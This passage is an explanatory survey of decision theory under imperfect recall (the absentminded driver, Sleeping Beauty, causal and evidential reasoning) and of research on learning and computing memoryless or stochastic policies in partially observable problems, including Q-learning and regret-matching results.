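*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far this result extends when the rest of the world responds to the agent's policy and not just to its actions. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. A causal reasoner normally takes both boxes. But if it thinks it has an even chance of being a simulation run by the predictor, it expects to gain $499,500 more by taking only the closed box. Cooper and colleagues find beliefs that make causal reasoning agree with the best policy whenever the response to the policy is smooth enough to have a slope. In some problems where the response jumps, no reasonable beliefs do this.

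### When every small change makes things worse

A policy can pass the local test and still be poor. As Dai's post notes, several choices may be optimal at the intersection even though only one is optimal in the bar. Dai also proposed a simple example, in which the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the end of the road 2. The driver's expected payoff is then

V(p) = 1 − p + 2p².

Always continuing is worth 2 and requires no random choices. But suppose the driver plans to always exit, which is worth 1. He then knows he is at the first intersection. If he continued, his other self would exit at the second, and he would get 0 instead of 1. He therefore exits, which is correct given what he expects of himself.

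He is stuck at *p* = 0 because the payoff curve has slope 4*p* − 1, so any small increase in *p* from there lowers his payoff. He earns more than 1 only once *p* exceeds 1/2. A program that follows the slope uphill ends at "always exit" if it starts below *p* = 1/4 and at "always continue" if it starts above.

The slope is zero at p = 1/4, so this policy also passes the test. The driver expects 4/5 from either action and sees no reason to change, even though V(1/4) = 0.875 is the lowest payoff on the curve. The original problem avoids this difficulty because only one policy passes.

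Aumann and colleagues accept that the driver can fail to coordinate with himself in this way, but answer that he has to coordinate by planning before he sets out. That is reasonable for a driver who has an evening in the bar to plan, but it means that his beliefs and reasoning at the intersection can only confirm a plan he already has, not replace it.

### The evidential alternative

Aumann and colleagues reject the assumption that the driver should evaluate each *p* as though he used it at both intersections. Evidential decision theory keeps it, because an evidential reasoner treats its present choice as evidence of what it does wherever it has the same information. This assumption led the driver to the wrong choice in the earlier analysis, but he can avoid that error by forming his beliefs differently.

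Instead of counting intersections, he gives each complete trip its ordinary probability under the *p* he is considering, then divides that probability equally among the intersections on that trip. With p = 2/3, the first intersection gets 1/3 + ½ · 2/3 = 2/3, rather than 0.6. A trip past both intersections now counts as two halves, not twice, so his expected payoff is

(½ + ½) · 4p(1 − p) + (½ + ½) · p² = V(p),

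and he chooses 2/3, as he did in the bar. He has to work out the beliefs afresh for each *p*. If he held them at the values for p = 2/3, he would prefer 5/12.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this second way of forming beliefs reasonable, but warn that it exposes a person to a losing series of bets. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone faces a situation once or twice, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which philosophers disagree about whether Sleeping Beauty should give "once" a probability of 1/2 or 1/3. If she gives it 1/2, she accepts a bet that pays $1.10 if the answer is "once" and costs $1 otherwise. But she accepts it each time she faces the situation, so she ends up with either $1.10 or −$2, an average loss of 45 cents.

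That loss depends on her valuing each bet on its own. An evidential reasoner with the same beliefs knows that accepting once means accepting every time, so she counts the loss as $2 and declines. A causal reasoner who gives "once" a probability of 1/3 also declines. But an evidential reasoner with the 1/3 belief counts the double loss in both the probability and the payoff, so she turns down some good bets, such as one that wins $3 or loses $1. Tewolde and colleagues credit several philosophers and computer scientists with pairing each decision theory with the belief that suits it, including Rachael Briggs in 2010 and Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in 2022.

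In Dai's example, the evidential driver avoids the trap because he compares whole policies and picks "always continue". With two or more observations, he can still fall into a trap, because he reconsiders his choice at one observation while holding his choices at the others fixed. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a person picks left or right, forgets, and picks again. Two rights pay more than two lefts, and a mismatch pays less than either. Someone who plans to pick left both times has no reason to change either choice alone.

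Conitzer raised a more basic objection in 2015. The evidential argument works if a choice is evidence only about other choices made on the same observation. But two situations can look different and be otherwise symmetric, as when someone wakes in a red room one day and a blue room the next, with the same stakes in both. What she does in the red room is then good evidence of what she would do in the blue one. Conitzer showed that an evidential reasoner who takes this into account can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. To avoid this, she would have to ignore evidence that she should use under her own theory, or go back to judging whole policies in advance.

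## Experiments on learning and computing memoryless policies

Unlike the driver, a program that learns from reward has to find its policy by trial and error. The usual learning rules of the early 1990s assumed that the program could see the full state. Singh and colleagues worked out what a program learns from two of these rules when it can't see the full state.

### What TD(0) and Q-learning learn when states look alike

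TD(0), a form of temporal-difference learning, estimates how much reward a fixed policy will collect. After each step, it moves its estimate V(X) for the observation X a little way towards

R + γV(X′),

where R is the reward just received and X′ is the next observation. TD(0) does not wait for the later rewards but uses the current estimate for X′ in their place. This works in an MDP.

When several hidden states share an observation, the estimates still converge, but usually to the wrong values. In one example, the agent is sent at random to one of two states that look different. Each leads, without reward, to its own next state, and these two next states share an observation. One gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 0. TD(0) learns a single average value for the shared observation and uses it for both earlier states, although one of them always leads to the reward of 2. A Monte Carlo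 method would learn different values for the earlier states because it averages the rewards that actually follow each one.

Q-learning estimates a value Q(X, a) for each action at each observation, and moves it towards R + γ maxₐ′ Q(X′, a′). In an MDP, it finds the best policy as long as the program keeps trying every action in every state, however it explores. Singh and colleagues prove that with hidden states, Q-learning still converges if the exploring policy stays fixed, but the values it reaches depend on how often that policy visits each hidden state.

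In their two-state example, the agent earns 1 when it switches actions and loses 1 when it repeats one. Suppose it explores by choosing A 60% of the time, with γ = 0.9. It is then in 1a, where B is the right action, 60% of the time, so B earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average and A earns −0.2. Q-learning calculates values as if the agent will take the higher-valued action from then on, so it arrives at Q(B) = 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 and Q(A) = −0.2 + 0.9 · 2 = 1.6. A program that picks the action with the higher value will always choose B, and its return will be −8 or −10 instead of 2.

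If the program explores with a fair coin, both values are correctly 0. But equal values do not determine how often to choose each action, and a program that takes the action with the highest value will settle on A or B. The driver's two actions are also equally good at p = 2/3, so he could not learn from a table of action values to continue two times out of three. Q-learning looks for a single best action at each observation, but the best policy here chooses between actions at random.

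### Shifting probability a little at a time

*Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, 1995) describes an algorithm that adjusts the action probabilities themselves. It alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it to maximize the average reward per step.

To evaluate the policy, the program runs it and tracks the average reward. Each time it takes action *a* on observation *m*, it starts a new sum of the rewards that follow, subtracting the average reward from each. Q(m, a) is the mean of these sums, and V(m) is the mean of Q(m, a) over the actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Long sums are noisy, so the program discounts later rewards at first and gradually raises the discount factor to 1.

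To improve the policy, the program moves a small fraction ε of the probability at each observation to the action with the highest Q. Jaakkola and colleagues prove that the average reward then changes by

ε Σ P(m) [maxₐ Q(m, a) − V(m)],

plus an error of order ε², where P(m) is how often the agent sees *m*. The program is following the slope of the payoff curve, as policy-gradient methods do. The shift has to be small because it also changes how often the agent is in each hidden state, and the Q values reflect the old frequencies.

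Suppose the two-state agent chooses A with probability 0.1. It is usually in 1b, where A is right, so the immediate reward for A averages 1.6 more than for B. A also takes the agent to 1a, where B is right and the agent will probably choose it, which adds another 1.6 to the advantage of A. Raising the probability of A to 0.11 therefore raises the average reward from −0.64 to about −0.61. The advantage of A shrinks to zero as its probability reaches 1/2, and the algorithm stops there. In other problems it may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

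The 1995 paper contains no experiments. Three years later, Williams and Singh tested a modified version of its algorithm on four problems in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. Their program updated its policy after every step and kept each action's probability at 0.02 or higher so that it continued to explore. On the two-state problem, it started with a probability of 0.1 for A and came close to 1/2 within 50,000 steps. It also learned a five-move version of scissors-paper-stone against a simulated opponent that exploits any predictable pattern in its play, with every probability within 0.01 of the optimum.

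The other two problems have no opponent. One is a grid of 11 cells in which the agent senses only the walls to its east and west and whether it has reached the goal or a penalty cell. In the other, a dispatcher sends jobs to three servers, each of which is fastest at one type of job. The dispatcher sees only the type of the waiting job, not how busy the servers are.

| Problem (average reward per step) | Best deterministic memoryless policy | Learned stochastic policy | Policy with memory |
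|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state problem | −1 | close to 0 | 1 |
| Grid | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.12 |
| Servers | 0.87 | 0.95 | not tested |

In the server problem, random choice helps by spreading the load without any information about the queues. The best fixed rule sends every job to the server that is fastest at it, but half of all jobs are type 1, so their server fills up and the system drops 13% of jobs. The learned policy randomly sends a quarter of the type 1 jobs to the server for type 3, the rarest type, and the system drops only 5%.

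Williams and Singh show only single runs, which they describe as representative, and they use different learning settings for each problem. In the grid, the learned policy earned about twice as much as the best fixed rule, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap between that rule and the method with memory.

The deterministic figure for the grid comes from John Loch and Satinder Singh, who were looking for good fixed rules in the same year. They used Sarsa(λ), which resembles Q-learning but updates towards the value of the action the program takes next, not the highest value available. Its estimates therefore fit the policy the program is following. λ sets how much the estimates rely on the rewards the program goes on to receive. At 0 the method looks one step ahead, as TD(0) does, and at 1 it is a Monte Carlo method.

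In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling credit Loch and Singh with showing that such methods often find very good memoryless policies. Some of Q-learning's trouble with hidden states therefore comes from its one-step estimates, and a program can avoid that trouble without choosing actions at random.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

All these methods search step by step and can miss the best policy. Michael Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, even for a planner who knows every reward and transition probability (cited in Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026, *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*). No known method solves every NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. With 10 actions and 20 observations, there are 10²⁰ deterministic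 memoryless policies. An MDP with 10 actions and 20 states has as many, but the planner can choose the best action in each state separately. When states are hidden, the action chosen at one observation affects which states are likely behind the others.

The problem is still hard when random choice is allowed. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* cites proofs that it is NP-complete to decide whether any strategy, random or not, reaches a given payoff, even when it is guaranteed that either some strategy reaches it or all of them miss it by a fixed margin.

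The driver's payoff is a polynomial in *p*, and a decision problem can represent any polynomial in the action probabilities. Finding the best strategy is therefore as hard as maximizing an arbitrary polynomial of this kind. To represent 2x²y − 3xyz, for example, let *x*, *y* and *z* be the probabilities of going left at three information sets. Chance picks one of two branches with equal probability. In the first, the agent meets the *x* set twice and the *y* set once, and wins 4 if it always goes left. In the second, it meets each of the three sets once and loses 6 if it always goes left. All other outcomes pay 0, so the agent's expected payoff is 2x²y − 3xyz.

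### Recent experiments

In December 2025, van Zuijlen and Antunes published a fast method for finding deterministic policies with a clock. It starts with any fixed rule for each time step and improves one step at a time, sweeping forwards and then backwards. At each step, it calculates how likely each hidden state is given the observation, then switches to the action with the highest expected reward. It cannot improve all the steps at once, because changing one step alters which hidden states are likely later and the value of earlier actions. The expected reward never falls, and the method stops when changing the rule at any single step would bring no gain.

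On a randomly generated problem with 20 hidden states and six time steps, the method found the best of 16,777,216 possible policies after changing 11 actions. On a problem with 200 hidden states, 50 observations, 50 actions and 20 time steps, it took 0.7 seconds. A policy-gradient method took 516 seconds to reach the same expected reward, even though it could choose actions at random.

van Zuijlen and Antunes doubt that stochastic memoryless policies are better in general, and cite a 2023 study by Cohen and Parmentier. In that study, a planning method for memoryless policies came within 20% of the best possible value, memory included, on 60% of a large set of problems. Their own experiments cannot settle the matter. With a clock, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so the policy-gradient method had nothing to gain from randomness. The results show that a clock makes good fixed rules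 quick to compute, but the server and grid problems had no clock.

Kohler and colleagues studied a case in which the designer wants a deterministic policy so that people can read it. They trained decision trees, which apply a few tests to the state and then select an action. During training, the program has access only to the test results since its last move. It can run another test or make a move, which erases the results. In this setup, a decision tree is a deterministic memoryless policy whose observations are the test results.

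The test was a grid of four cells with the goal at the bottom right. A decision tree can solve it by checking only whether the agent is in the left column, moving right if it is and down otherwise. Yet most training runs ended with a tree that checks nothing and always moves in the same direction. Across many learning settings, Q-learning found the right tree in 3% of runs, but it solved the same grid in 50% of runs when given the state.

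As a check, Kohler and colleagues repeated the training on a classification task in which actions do not affect the next state. Hidden states cause no difficulty in such a task, and the same algorithms consistently found the best tree. This is good evidence that partial observability caused the failures, though it comes from one very small grid. The grid also has a good random policy, which goes right or down without asking any questions. This policy beats every tree for some values of the reward for asking a question, but Kohler and colleagues rule it out because random trees are hard to interpret.

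*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Emanuel Tewolde and four co-authors, February 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests eight solvers on 61 problems, some random and others modelled on practical reasons for forgetting. On 44.3% of the problems, plain gradient descent reached the best value that any solver found. A method called regret matching plus did so on 70.5%, and a close relative of it on 73.8%.

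For each action, regret matching plus keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current mix. It resets negative totals to zero, then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total. If the driver starts with a fair coin, his *p* goes from 0.5 to 1, then to 0.2, then to 0.66, and settles at 2/3. Unlike gradient descent, regret matching plus does not need a well-chosen step size. Tewolde's team tried four step sizes for gradient descent on each problem and kept the best, so the comparison did not unfairly favour regret matching.

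The percentages count how often a solver came first or tied, but don't measure its margin. On one problem with 2.2 million nodes, for example, regret matching plus reached 16.36 and gradient descent 16.20. The best value found is also not always the optimum. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the optimum if it finishes, finished on only 27.9% of the problems. On a random problem with 12,200 nodes, Gurobi took almost two hours to reach 1.00, while gradient descent stopped at 0.97 and regret matching plus at 0.93.

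Much worse results are possible. Tewolde's team constructed the payoff (xᵏ − ε)²/ε, where *x* is again the probability of one action. With ε = 0.1, the payoff is 0.1 at x = 0 and 8.1 at x = 1, but it falls as *x* increases from 0 until xᵏ reaches 0.1. With k = 20, that point is at about x = 0.89, so 89% of random starting points lead to the payoff of 0.1. All the gradient descent and regret matching methods get stuck there when they start in this range. Raising *k* and lowering ε makes the range wider and the loss greater.

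Regret matching does particularly badly on another of their examples, the payoff 16x²(1 − x)², which is highest for a fair coin, where it is 1, and is 0 for either fixed action. Starting from any x between 0 and 1 other than 1/2, regret matching jumps to a fixed action on its first update and stays there because the slope is zero. Gradient descent finds the fair coin if it starts close enough to it. A solver that does well on most problems can therefore fail on those where randomness helps most.

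The study left POMDPs for future work. It tested the methods on finite trees that the solver can read in full, so its rankings do not show which method would suit a program that must learn the rewards from experience.

### A coin or a bit of memory

If a memoryless program does badly, its designer can let it choose at random or give it a little memory. In 1999, Peshkin and colleagues tried adding memory. Their cart has to drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back, but it cannot detect whether it is carrying a load, so between the two points its observations don't show which way it should go. They gave it one bit of external memory, which it could read with each observation and change by taking an action. The cart can set the bit when it unloads and clear it when it loads, then drive right or left depending on the bit.

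In most runs, two learning methods found the shortest route, which takes nine steps. Peshkin and colleagues then added a second loading point, where loading brought a penalty. Sarsa(1) no longer reliably learned a good policy, because after a bad trip it lowered the value of every action along the way. A policy-search method, which adjusted unlikely actions more than likely ones, still came close to the best route.

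Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The Act of Remembering*, found that learning to use even one bit of memory can be hard. Their agent has to reach a cookie, but an invisible force usually pushes it down when it tries to go up. A button turns the force off. One bit would be enough to record whether the agent has pressed the button, but neither Q-learning nor a second method that looks five steps ahead learned to use it reliably.

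The short-sighted one-step estimate again causes the trouble. If the agent writes "force off" before it has pressed the button, its next observation looks like one from which it can soon reach the cookie, so the estimate gives the false note a high value. Toro Icarte and colleagues had more success with a memory that can store only observations the agent has actually made. In two corridor tasks, a program with room for six such observations learned to reach the goal, while one with a standard recurrent neural network did no better than chance.

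When memory works, it usually helps more than randomness, as in the two-state problem and the grid. But the program has to learn both what to write and how to act on it, and it may not find the best policy even when its memory is large enough for that policy. The program has less to learn with a stochastic policy, which makes such a policy a reasonable choice when the program cannot use a bit of memory reliably or may not have one.

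### Agents built without memory

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* describes several reasons why designers sometimes remove memory on purpose, not all of which favour random choice. Programs for very large games often use a compressed model that merges similar situations and discards details. The designers can choose which details to discard, and they judge the resulting strategy by how well it plays in the full game. They usually avoid absentmindedness, so the loss of memory is not in itself a reason to randomise.

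Teammates who cannot communicate also resemble one player with imperfect recall, because each acts without knowing what the others have seen. If each member can follow a separate instruction, the team is not absentminded and some plan without random choices is optimal. Choosing at random can help if the members are identical copies that must all follow the same rule, as the driver must at both intersections. Absentmindedness can also arise when developers repeatedly test a program that cannot tell tests from real use and does not remember earlier tests.

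Privacy requirements give the clearest case for choosing at random. Suppose an AI system looks for blood donors and has to delete what it learns about anyone unsuitable. Tewolde's team modeled this as a search problem resembling the game Battleship, except that the player remembers hits and forgets misses. After a miss, the player has the same information as before, so a deterministic rule would choose the same wrong square on every remaining turn. A player who chooses at random will sometimes repeat a miss, but can also find the next ship.
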